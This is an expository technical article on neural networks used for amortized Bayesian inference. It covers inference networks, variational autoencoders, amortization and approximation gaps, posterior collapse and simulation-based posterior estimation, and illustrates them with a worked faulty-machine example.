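# Neural networks inside probabilistic models: amortized inference, learned surrogates and the transparency of the whole system

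## Probabilistic models and the places where neural networks enter them

A generative model is a probability distribution that describes how hidden causes produce observed data. Physicists, doctors and engineers write such models to infer causes from data, such as a disease from its symptoms or particles from the energy they leave in a detector. Someone with a little training can read such a model and see what it assumes, but computing with it is often too slow to be useful. Since the 1990s, researchers have used neural networks for more and more of that computation. The networks are fast, but nobody can read them the way they can read the model. To know what the whole system will do, one has to know both what the written model implies and how far the networks' output departs from it.

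### A machine with a hidden fault

Suppose a machine has a hidden fault with probability 0.01. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.05 if there is none. These three numbers fully specify the generative model. The fault is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in the model that has to be inferred. The 0.01 is the prior, the probability of a fault before any data arrive. The 0.9 and 0.05 make up the likelihood, the probability of the observation under each possible value of the latent variable.

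When the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over the latent variable in the light of the data. With *x* for the fault and *y* for the alarm, it reads

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

The numerator for a fault is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The denominator is the total probability that the alarm sounds, which is 0.009 with a fault plus 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 without one, or 0.0585. The posterior probability of a fault is therefore 0.009/0.0585, or about 0.154. The alarm is fairly reliable, but faults are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by more than five to one.

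Now add a rule that stops the machine whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.10. After an alarm, the machine stops.

### Why exact posteriors are usually out of reach

This model has one latent variable with two values, so its denominator has two terms. In general, the denominator is a sum or an integral over every combination of values that the latent variables could take. In some special cases, the integral has a known form. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a coin that lands heads once and whose unknown bias *x* has a beta prior. The posterior is then another beta distribution. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the posterior density is 2*x*, and the probability that the bias exceeds 0.7 is 0.51.

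Their harder case is the Captcha, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from bots. A program that draws a random string and then distorts it is a generative model of Captchas, with the string as latent variable and the image as observation. Inverting that program exactly means summing over all possible strings. If each string has six characters, and each character is an upper-case letter, a lower-case letter or a digit, there are nearly 57 billion strings, and each can be distorted in many ways. The posterior would still be useful, because an image can be ambiguous. One of their images is so noisy that the string could be "aG8BPY" or "aG8RPY", and the posterior gives probability to both readings, while a single best guess would hide the uncertainty.

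Statisticians therefore approximate the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo generates a sequence of hypotheses in which, in the long run, each appears in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs only the numerator of Bayes' rule. Variational inference fixes a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Both methods start over with each new observation. That is tolerable for one dataset, but Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, point to fields such as climate modeling and genomics where analysts face thousands or millions of these problems on a tight budget.

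For many scientific simulators, even the numerator of Bayes' rule can't be computed in practice. Zhao, Scherf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectra* that a simulator can readily produce synthetic data even when its likelihood is intractable or takes too much computation to evaluate. The same output can usually arise through an enormous number of combinations of internal random events, and the likelihood would have to sum over all of them.

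### Probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is an ordinary computer program with two extra constructs, one that draws a random value from a distribution and one that conditions the program on an observed value. Stan, PyMC, Pyro and Gen are major languages for writing them. The faulty machine takes three lines:

```
fault = sample bernoulli(0.01)
p = 0.9 if fault else 0.05
observe bernoulli(p) = alarm
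```

The code for finding the posterior is in a separate inference engine, which accepts any program in the language. A simple engine runs the program many times and weights each run by the probability of the observation in that run. Out of 10,000 runs, about 100 contain a fault and get a weight of 0.9 each, 90 in total. The other 9,900 get 0.05 each, 495 in total. The runs with a fault have 90/585 of the total weight, which is 0.154 again.

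Even without a neural network, the posterior that a careful reader expects from such a program can differ from what the software computes, though the two agree for programs as simple as the faulty machine example. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, considers a program that draws *x* from a standard normal distribution and then observes that *x*² equals 4. By symmetry, the answer must be −2 or +2 with probability one half each. But the usual method in these languages, which combines probabilities for discrete quantities with densities for continuous ones, assigns each value a "probability" of 2. Some engines fail silently because every run gets a weight of zero. Others require the user to add artificial noise to the observation, which changes the model.

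### Model transparency and system transparency

Suppose the engineers replace the exact calculation with an inference network, a neural network trained to return an approximate posterior for a given observation. When the alarm sounds, the network outputs 0.05, which is below the 0.10 threshold, so the machine keeps running.

Every line of the model is as readable as before, and so is the stopping rule. An inspector could read both, calculate 0.154 by hand and confidently predict that the machine would stop. The system has *model transparency* because a person can read what the generative model assumes. It lacks *system transparency* because a person can't tell from the readable parts what the whole system will infer and do. Model transparency yields system transparency only if something keeps the network's output consistent with the model, and the model's text alone can't do that.

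This can happen even if the network is well trained. Under the same likelihood, 0.05 is almost exactly the right answer for a machine that develops faults with probability 0.003. If the engineers trained the network with that prior and later corrected the program to 0.01, the network would still output 0.05. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that an amortized network, which researchers train once and then reuse for new observations, is reusable only under the prior that generated its training data. Scientists do revise their priors. For example, astronomers may change what they expect of a single gravitational-wave event after learning more about the whole population of sources. According to *PriorGuide* (2025), the traditional remedy is to retrain the network from scratch.

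With two possible values, one can easily correct the posterior without retraining by multiplying each probability by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. When the machine's prior changes from 0.01 to 0.05, this correction takes the exact posterior from 0.154 to 0.486. In larger problems, the network supplies samples rather than a complete table of probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues note that reweighting becomes inefficient when the new posterior concentrates where the old samples are sparse. The correction also requires knowing which prior the network was trained on, which the current text of the program doesn't record.

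### Measuring the departure

Most methods for training inference networks minimize some form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Write *p* for the exact posterior and *q* for the approximation. The forward and reverse divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

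with integrals in place of sums for continuous variables. Each is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They differ in where they look for errors. The forward divergence averages over the posterior, so it penalizes an approximation for giving little probability to something the posterior considers likely. If *q* is zero anywhere that *p* is not, the penalty is infinite; *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) uses the term "zero avoiding" for this. The reverse divergence averages over the approximation, so the penalty falls on probability placed where the posterior has little or none. Leaving out something that the posterior allows costs comparatively little.

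For the machine after an alarm, with natural logarithms, the numbers come out like this:

| Network's probability of a fault | Forward KL | Reverse KL | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 (exact) | 0 | 0 | stops |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.054 | keeps running |
| 0.5 | 0.264 | 0.326 | stops |
| 0 | infinite | 0.167 | keeps running |

By either measure 0.05 is a much better approximation than 0.5, but 0.5 leads to the right action and 0.05 to the wrong one, because a divergence does not depend on where the threshold lies. The last row is more worrying. A network that assigns the fault zero probability has a reverse divergence of only 0.167, about half that of a network that outputs 0.5, so training on the reverse divergence would favor zero over 0.5.

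If the network can represent the exact posterior, both divergences have the same minimum and the choice between them matters less. The choice matters more when the family of approximations is too small to include the exact posterior. According to *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024), minimizing the reverse divergence then tends to give distributions that are too narrow and sit on a single peak of the posterior, while minimizing the forward divergence gives distributions that are too wide and cover all the peaks. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) uses the common labels "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" for these behaviors, respectively, and qualifies them with "often" and "typically".

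Saad's squared variable shows how forward and reverse training differ. Suppose a slightly noisy measurement of *x*² gives 4, so the posterior has two narrow peaks near −2 and +2. Suppose also that the network can only output a single bell curve. Forward training produces a curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of about 2, so its highest point is at a value the posterior almost rules out. Reverse training produces a narrow curve around one peak, with no sign that the other exists. Which failure is worse depends on how the answer will be used. Someone looking for hazards would probably choose the wide curve, since the narrow one can look precise while omitting a real possibility.

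### Where amortization came from

Amortized inference means training one network to map any observation to an approximate posterior, instead of computing each posterior afresh. The term comes from accounting, and here it means that the computation spent on training is spread over many later uses. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning*, describe amortization as turning a separate optimization for every observation into a single regression problem. Because one set of weights is trained to do well on average, its approximation for a particular observation can be less accurate than one optimized for that observation alone. They call this loss of accuracy by its standard name, the amortization gap.

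Inference networks were in use before they had that name. In 1995 Hinton, Dayan and colleagues published *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks*, which describes how to train a model they called a Helmholtz machine, after the nineteenth-century physicist who held that perception relies on a generative model. The machine has two sets of connections. Generative connections run from the top layer of hidden units down to the input and define the model. Recognition connections run upward from the input and estimate which hidden units caused it, so they act as an inference network.

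Training alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, the recognition connections take a real input and produce a guess at its hidden causes, and the algorithm adjusts the generative connections so that they would reconstruct the input from that guess. In the sleep phase, the recognition connections are off and the generative model runs freely from the top, producing a made-up input that Hinton and colleagues call a "fantasy". The hidden causes of this input are known because the model generated it from them, so the algorithm can adjust the recognition connections to make them more likely to recover those causes. This avoids computing the posterior for a real input, which takes exponential time.

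The paper acknowledges two weaknesses. The sleep phase trains the recognition connections on fantasies, which look quite unlike real data early in training. It also minimizes the forward divergence, while the algorithm's overall cost function contains the reverse one. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) also notes that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. The variational autoencoder, a later design, trains its recognition network on real data rather than fantasies.

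Another weakness is that the recognition connections treat the hidden units within a layer as independent. Suppose an input has two equally good explanations, *a* or *b*, but not both at once. On such fantasies, independent units can do no better than switch on with probability one half each, so a quarter of the guesses contain both causes and another quarter contain neither. Hinton and colleagues argue that the method can still work because the wake phase pushes the generative model toward explanations that the recognition network can represent. On a toy problem with images of horizontal and vertical bars, the remaining mismatch after two million examples was only 0.08 bits.

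That defense works because the generative model is free to change. When a person has written the model and wants it kept as written, the model doesn't adapt to the network, and the whole mismatch ends up in the inferences. In the bars experiment, Hinton and colleagues had to force some of the generative weights to be positive to get a solution that a person could easily interpret. Without the constraint, the algorithm still found the correct distribution, but in a much more complicated form.

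*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) uses the term "amortized inference" and describes algorithms that do computation in advance so that later queries run quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) applied the idea to people. Most inference algorithms have no memory, so they repeat the full computation even for a question they have already answered. Gershman and Goodman suspected that people store parts of earlier inferences and build on them.

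The researchers told 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5, and every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior does and 0.3 if not. Some participants answered a simple question before a harder one whose calculation includes the simple one as a step, and the rest answered them in the reverse order. The researchers then put each person's own answer to the simple question, right or wrong, into the formula for the harder one. The resulting predictions correlated with people's actual answers to the harder question when the simple question came first (r = 0.28), but not when it came second (r = −0.11, not significant). In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster, relative to a control question, when they had already answered the simple one.

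A correlation of 0.28 is modest, and no neural network was involved. But reuse passes errors along in networks too, just as people who misjudged the simple question tended to make a corresponding error on the harder one. An inference network stores far more than one answer, and Shreshtth and colleagues warn that it becomes less accurate when the process generating the data differs from the training conditions.

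### Five places for a network

A neural network can do all of the inference. In the example of the machine that should have stopped, the trained network maps the alarm to a probability without using Bayes' rule.

A neural network can also propose hypotheses for the written probabilistic model to score. For example, if any of a machine's forty parts may have failed, there are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations of working and failed parts, too many to score. The network proposes a few hundred plausible combinations, and the program computes how well each explains the alarms. Importance weights correct for the network proposing some combinations more often than others. The model's scores therefore help determine the answer, but a combination that the network never proposes gets no score.

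The network may also replace the likelihood. The 0.9 might come from a slow physical simulation of the sensor, which engineers replace with a surrogate, a fast learned approximation. Bayes' rule is still applied correctly, but to numbers that may be inaccurate. If the surrogate gives 0.5 where the simulation would give 0.9, the posterior falls to 0.092 and the machine keeps running.

In other systems the network is part of the model itself. A diagram can show that the alarm depends on the fault and on the room temperature, while a network supplies the conditional distribution, which gives the probability of an alarm for each combination of the two. This also reduces model transparency. A person can see which variables depend on which, but not how strongly, or even whether a warmer room makes an alarm more or less likely.

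Finally, a network can choose the actions. Van de Meent and colleagues describe the explicit way to decide with a model, which is to simulate each available action and its consequences, then take the one with the best outcome. This takes a lot of computation, which a trained policy avoids by using a network to map a situation directly to an action. Such a policy could leave the machine running even while the system displays the correct posterior of 0.154.

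## The encoder of a variational autoencoder

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is the best-known system in which a neural network, the encoder, does all of the inference. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) introduced it at about the same time. A VAE gets its likelihood from a second network, the decoder, rather than from a person, as in the faulty-machine example. Training adjusts both networks together, so the encoder can change the model as well as give wrong inferences about it.

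### From image to latent variables and back

A variational autoencoder can model black-and-white images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side, with 50 latent variables. As before, *x* stands for the latent variables and *y* for the observation. The prior makes the latent variables independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The decoder takes their 50 values and returns 784 probabilities, one for each pixel. To generate an image, one draws 50 numbers from the prior, runs the decoder and flips a weighted coin for each pixel. Nobody decides in advance what the latent variables mean, and they need not mean anything a person would recognize.

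The inference network, called the encoder in a VAE, runs in the opposite direction. It takes an image and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable. Each pair defines a bell curve, and together the curves make up the approximate posterior. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the encoder as predicting the values that a separate optimization would find for each image. For 60,000 training images, those optimizations would have to find six million numbers.

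During training, the system draws latent values from the approximate posterior, and the decoder computes how probable the original image is given those values. Training depends on calculating how a small change in each weight would change the result, and the random draw is an obstacle to this calculation. Kingma and Welling got around it with the reparameterization trick, which draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution and computes *x* = μ + σε. If μ is 1.2, σ is 0.5 and ε is −0.4, then *x* is 1.0, and raising μ by 0.1 raises *x* by 0.1. The calculation can therefore run from the decoder back into the encoder. In their experiments, one draw per image was enough as long as each training step used about 100 images.

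### The evidence lower bound

The natural goal of training is to make the observed data probable under the model, that is, to maximize log *p*(*y*). This is the logarithm of the denominator in Bayes' rule, and for a VAE it is as intractable as ever. But one can split it into three terms:

$$\log p(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(x \mid y)}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(x \mid y)\,\|\,p(x))}_{\text{evidence lower bound, } \mathcal{L}(q)} + \mathrm{KL}(q(x \mid y)\,\|\,p(x \mid y))$$

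The first term measures reconstruction as the average log-probability of the original image when the latent values come from the encoder's distribution. The second penalizes moving that distribution away from the prior, so being specific about a latent variable helps only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. The third is the reverse KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the exact posterior. Nobody can compute it directly, but it is never negative, so the first two terms together can't exceed log *p*(*y*). They form the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which VAE training maximizes.

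We can check this by hand in the faulty machine example, where the network gave a fault probability of 0.05 after an alarm. The reconstruction term is 0.05 × log 0.9 + 0.95 × log 0.05 = −2.8512, and the divergence from the prior of 0.01 is 0.0413, so the ELBO is −2.8925. The alarm's true log-probability is log 0.0585 = −2.8387. The difference is 0.0538, which rounds to the reverse divergence of 0.054 found earlier.

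### Two sources of error

The shortfall of the ELBO is called the inference gap. Let *q*\* be the best approximation to the posterior of one particular observation within the chosen family, such as independent bell curves. Adding and subtracting its ELBO gives

$$\log p(y) - \mathcal{L}(q) = \underbrace{\log p(y) - \mathcal{L}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(q^*) - \mathcal{L}(q)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

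The approximation gap arises because no member of the family matches the posterior, and the amortization gap arises because the encoder doesn't return the best member. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) also separates out an optimization gap, which is how far the current encoder falls short of the best one the same architecture could implement. The faulty machine's whole error would be an optimization gap, since the network could have returned 0.154 but had learned the wrong number. More training can remove an optimization gap, but not the error that remains because an encoder is too small.

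Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10, with colors reduced to three bits per pixel). They trained VAEs with 50 latent variables and two families of approximate posterior, one made of independent bell curves and a flexible one that passes simple distributions through a series of learned, invertible transformations. To find *q*\*, they discarded the encoder's output and optimized the approximation separately for each of 1,000 training images, or 100 for CIFAR-10. They estimated log *p*(*y*) with computationally intensive sampling methods that don't rely on the encoder alone.

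The results are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms:

| Images | Approximating family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | bell curves | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | bell curves | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| CIFAR-10 (3-bit) | bell curves | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |
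| CIFAR-10 (3-bit) | flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 43.72 |

On the digits, the two gaps were about equal. On the photographs, amortization accounted for most of the error, and the flexible family helped little because an increase in one gap partly offset the reduction in the other. If the whole error came from misplaced means, spread evenly over the 50 latent variables, each mean would be off by about a third of a posterior standard deviation on the digits and about 1.4 on the photographs.

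The estimates of log *p*(*y*) are themselves lower bounds, but in a check on simulated data they were accurate to within 0.1 nat for the digits and clothing and within 1 nat for the photographs. These errors are too small to change the ranking on CIFAR.

With bell curves, enlarging the encoder from 200 to 500 units per layer reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. In another test, Cremer and colleagues froze a decoder and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with bell curves and about 13 with flexible distributions, while the approximation gap fell much less, from 1.91 to between 0.43 and 0.78. So the flexible distributions helped mainly because their extra parameters made the encoder more capable.

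Those were small models by today's standards, but recent work still treats amortization as a major source of error. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) cites earlier findings that it is often the dominant one. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) measured this error in neural processes, networks that infer a whole function from a set of observed points. The exact posterior was a bell curve that the network could represent exactly, so the approximation gap was zero. When the encoder averaged its summaries of the points, the amortization gap shrank roughly as *n* to the power −0.81, where *n* is the number of points. When it also averaged products of those summaries, which carry the information needed for the variance, the exponent was −1.75. Going from 10 points to 100 would cut the error by a factor of 6 in the first design and 56 in the second. Averaging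 discards information that a larger network after the averaging step could not recover.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a neural network's internal activity into features that a person might recognize. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats these autoencoders as amortized inference and notes that their simple encoders can miss a better sparse code.

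### How the encoder changes the model

VAE training can raise the ELBO by improving the encoder, by fitting the data better, or by changing the decoder so that its posteriors are easier for the encoder to match. Suppose one model gives the data a log-probability of −89 with an inference gap of 4 nats, and another gives −91 with a gap of 1. Their ELBOs are −93 and −92, so maximizing the ELBO selects the second model, even though it fits the data worse.

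Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, worked this out for a model simple enough to solve exactly. Two hidden quantities change over time, each keeping a fraction λ of its previous value and receiving some random noise, and the observation is their noisy sum. The model has no neural network, and the approximation is the best in its family for every observation, so any bias comes from the family alone. The posterior becomes more correlated as λ grows, which makes a family of independent distributions fit worse and loosens the bound. The maximum of the bound therefore lies at too small a λ. In their example the true value is 0.9, and their formulas put the estimate at about 0.74. The corresponding decay time of the hidden quantities falls from about 9.5 time steps to just over 3. A scientist using such a model to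 find out whether natural scenes vary slowly would get a misleading answer, even though the model's equations were all correct.

A tighter bound doesn't necessarily reduce this bias, which depends on how much the gap varies with the parameter being learned. When Turner and colleagues estimated the observation noise instead of λ, two more accurate families erred in opposite directions, and the crudest family sometimes came closest to the true value.

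An encoder adds a further bias of this kind. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, rewrote the VAE objective as the log-probability of the data minus a penalty: the smallest average divergence from the exact posteriors that any available encoder can achieve. When the approximating family consists of bell curves, this penalty pushes the model's exact posteriors toward bell curves, and a limited encoder also pushes them to change with the image in a way the encoder can follow.

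Cremer and colleagues found that the family of distributions used in training strongly affected the shape of the posteriors a model learned. In the digit model trained with bell curves, the best bell curves fell short of the exact posterior by 1.43 nats. In the model trained on the same data with the flexible family, they fell short by 24.6 nats. Decoders with more capacity adapted further, with the approximation gap falling from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four.

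As with the wake-sleep algorithm, the encoder and model in a VAE agree partly because the model adapts to the encoder, so a small gap is weak evidence about how an encoder would perform on a fixed model. A model with written equations can also adapt to the encoder if training estimates the model's parameters. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* studies nonlinear mixed-effects models, in which individuals follow the same equation with different parameters. It finds that an amortization gap that persists through training leaves a residual convergence error on the order of the square root of the gap, so reducing the error tenfold would require reducing the gap a hundredfold.

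### Posterior collapse

In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the encoder returns the prior for every input and the decoder's output no longer depends on the latent variables. The penalty for leaving the prior is then zero. The inference gap is also zero, because the image carries no information about the latent variables and the exact posterior therefore equals the prior. A collapsed VAE thus does perfect inference by this measure, and a diagram of the model would still show an arrow from the latent variables to the image.

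The ELBO can gradually drive a model toward collapse. *λ-VAE* (2026) treats each latent variable as a noisy channel, with the encoder's mean as the signal and its standard deviation σ as the noise. The penalty keeps the total variance near 1, so more noise means less signal. The channel can then carry at most −log σ nats about the image: 2.3 nats when σ is 0.1, 0.1 when σ is 0.9 and nothing when σ is 1. As the signal weakens, the decoder responds less to changes in the encoder's output, which makes collapse more likely.

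Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derived a threshold for posterior collapse, which occurs when the noise variance assumed by the decoder exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. That eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. For example, if a linear decoder has one latent variable, the data have variance 1 and the assumed noise has variance 0.36, the latent variable has to account for the other 0.64. If the assumed noise has variance 1.2, it more than covers all the variation, so the best weight on the latent variable is zero. A better optimizer wouldn't help in this example, because the cause is the assumed noise variance, a number in the model that a reader could easily overlook.

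In other cases the course of training does matter. A common remedy, called annealing or warm-up, introduces part of the objective gradually so that the latent variables become useful before the full penalty applies. Cremer and colleagues trained models with and without a version of it. For clothing images and the flexible family, leaving it out reduced the inference gap from 6.35 to 4.13 nats but worsened the model's fit to the data by about 5.5 nats, so choosing by the gap alone would have meant picking the worse model. The exact posteriors also became much simpler.

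Collapse can also be partial. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, define collapse at individual points of the data space, where an average over the whole dataset could hide it. They note that many earlier remedies gave an unsatisfactory trade-off between reconstruction and the penalty, and that those guaranteeing identifiable latent variables restricted the network's architecture. They instead add a training loss that works with any architecture.

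### New observations

Rezende and colleagues reported in 2014 that their recognition network couldn't make accurate inferences about unseen data unless they added noise during training. In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, researchers trained a VAE on digits for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and the ELBO on test images got worse as training went on. They then froze the decoder at different stages of training and trained the encoder on the test images. The ELBO on those images now hardly got worse from stage to stage. This showed that the model had remained almost as good for new digits, and that most of the deterioration came from the encoder.

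A larger encoder can overfit, which complicates the advice to use one. In a test on clothing images, Cremer and colleagues found that a model trained with a larger encoder fit held-out images about as well as one trained with a flexible approximating family, but its ELBO on those images was significantly lower because the encoder had overfitted. The ELBO alone would not have shown that the two models fit about equally well, which is a simple example of a system lacking transparency.

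### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to start from the encoder's output and then optimize the approximation for each observation. This is called semi-amortized inference when training includes the extra steps. Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, point out that it requires more memory and computation as the number of steps grows, because training has to keep track of each one. In the image-compression experiments of *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, seven refinement steps per digit reduced the compressed size from 0.185 to 0.179 bits per pixel and increased compression time by 116.7%. On CIFAR-10, eight steps increased compression time by 46.2%.

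Refinement also provides a check on the encoder. With the decoder frozen, log *p*(*y*) doesn't change, so any rise in the ELBO is an equal fall in the divergence from the exact posterior. An engineer can refine the encoder's output for a few hundred recent observations and measure how much the ELBO rises. But the check can't detect an approximation gap, and it can easily miss a second peak because it relies on the reverse divergence. Covering only one of two equally probable, well-separated peaks adds just log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence, about half the amortization gap measured on MNIST. Refinement that starts near one peak will probably stay there.

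Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, trained a network to refine the approximate posterior. At each step, the network receives the current approximation and the gradient of the ELBO, and returns an improved approximation. An ordinary encoder is roughly the special case with one step. On digits, the learned procedure reached better approximations than standard optimizers in fewer steps, and it remained stable when run for hundreds of steps, although it was trained with 16. The resulting models fit somewhat better, with the negative log-probability falling from 84.14 to 83.84 nats on MNIST and from 5.823 to 5.64 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. The decoders were trained alongside the new procedure, so these gains don't measure how much closer the approximations came to the posterior of a fixed model. The procedure also requires extra computation for every observation.

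Pollastro and colleagues avoid repeated steps by having a second network adjust the encoder's weights for each input. They prove that the best ELBO this design can reach is at least as high as the original encoder's, but acknowledge that the proof doesn't guarantee better results after training. They report more accurate posteriors on synthetic data with a known decoder, and better bounds on held-out images. The synthetic test was easy, though, because the original encoder had a hidden layer of only two units and the evaluation used the same 5,000 points as the training.

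Shu and colleagues instead restricted the encoder, for example by adding noise to its input so that similar images had to receive similar posteriors. On test images, the inference gap fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats for digits and from 28.90 to 23.40 for silhouettes of objects. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56, even though the model's fit improved by a nat. The restriction adds no computation when the encoder is in use, but someone has to tune it. In a later comparison in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, only the lowest of several noise levels helped on CIFAR-10, and only by 0.001 bits per dimension. Restriction also strengthens the encoder's influence on the model, which Shu and colleagues see as a benefit because it prevents overfitting, but which doesn't help someone who needs the model's parameters to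 describe the world.

*Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* proposes freezing the decoder and training the encoder on an equal mixture of real images and images generated by the model, an idea borrowed from the sleep phase of the wake-sleep algorithm. On test digits this reduced the bits per pixel from 0.200 to 0.187, a saving of about 10 bits per image, and all of that gain came from better inference. The method slows training but not later use. In principle the model can supply unlimited training data from exactly the distribution that the encoder is supposed to invert, but generated images alone worked less well than the mixture, because even a well-trained decoder produced images that differed from real ones.

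## Posterior networks trained on simulated data

Neural posterior estimation trains only the inference network and leaves the simulator unchanged. Many scientists need this because their simulator's equations describe a real system, such as a neuron, a tumor or a gravitational lens. Training a variational autoencoder instead can change the model to make it easier for the encoder to invert. Neural posterior estimation amounts to the sleep phase of the wake-sleep algorithm, with a hand-written simulator in place of the learned generative connections.

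### Learning from simulated pairs

The method draws parameters *x* from the prior and runs the simulator on them to get data *y*. Repeating this produces a training set in which each observation is paired with the parameters that produced it. The network takes *y* and returns a distribution *q*(*x* | *y*), and training adjusts its weights to raise the log-probability of the *x* that produced *y*. Training doesn't require evaluating a likelihood. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Python library for this kind of inference, explains that the only requirement is a simulator that one can run. The network is often a normalizing flow, the kind of flexible distribution that Cremer and colleagues tested in VAEs. If the data are long, a second network usually compresses them into a short list of summaries first.

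The training loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[-\log q(x \mid y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(y)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x \mid y)\,\|\,q(x \mid y))\big] + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the average uncertainty that would remain even with exact inference, so the network can't change it. The other term is the forward KL divergence, averaged over the data that the simulator produces. It reaches zero only when the network returns the exact posterior for essentially all of those data, so the network can learn posteriors that nobody has computed.

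The faulty machine example shows why this works. Out of 10,000 simulated runs, about 585 have an alarm, and 90 of those have a fault. The single fault probability that gives the highest average log-probability across the runs with an alarm is the observed share of faults, 90/585, which is again 0.154.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The average in that formula weights each observation by how often the simulator produces it. A network that outputs 0.05 after an alarm has a forward divergence of 0.075 nats there, but alarms occur in only 5.85% of runs, so the mistake adds 0.0044 nats to the loss. If the machine also had a smoke detector that went off in one simulated run in a million, a training set of 10,000 runs would almost certainly contain no run in which it went off, and the network could return any probability for a smoking machine without affecting its loss.

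The guarantee also assumes unlimited simulations, a flexible enough network and training that finds the best weights. In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) point out that with a finite number of simulations the approximation can be arbitrarily bad. Their simplest test has ten unknown means, each with a standard normal prior and one noisy measurement. The exact posterior is a normal distribution that is easy to calculate. They trained a network on 1,024 simulations and then gave it measurements close to 2 in every dimension. The correct posterior has a mean near 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71 in each dimension, but the network's posterior collapsed to almost no width.

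Measurements of 2 are not especially unusual under this model, and a person who checked each one separately would notice nothing wrong. About 3% of simulated observations are at least as far from the center, which would be about 30 of the 1,024. But those 30 are spread in all directions of a ten-dimensional space, so few if any are near the observation in question.

### Prior-data fitted networks

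A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, applies the same training to a much broader prior. It takes a whole table as input, for example patients with known diagnoses plus one new patient, and outputs a distribution over the missing entry. TabPFN, first published in 2023, and TabICLv2 are well-known examples. To make training data, a program draws a random causal graph, assigns random functions to its nodes and passes noise through it. Some nodes become the columns of a table, and one becomes the label to predict. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, learns to predict hidden labels across millions of such tables. It can then predict the missing labels in a real table in a single pass, with no further training.

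The target is the posterior predictive distribution. Write *D* for the table, *z* for the features of the new row, *y* for its label and *t* for a task, meaning one possible data-generating process. Then

$$p(y \mid z, D) = \int p(y \mid z, t)\,p(t \mid z, D)\,dt$$

so an exact prediction would average over every process in the prior, each weighted by how well it explains the table. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, prove that this distribution is the unique minimizer of the training loss. Their proof uses the same argument as above and has the same limit, since it covers only tables that the prior generates.

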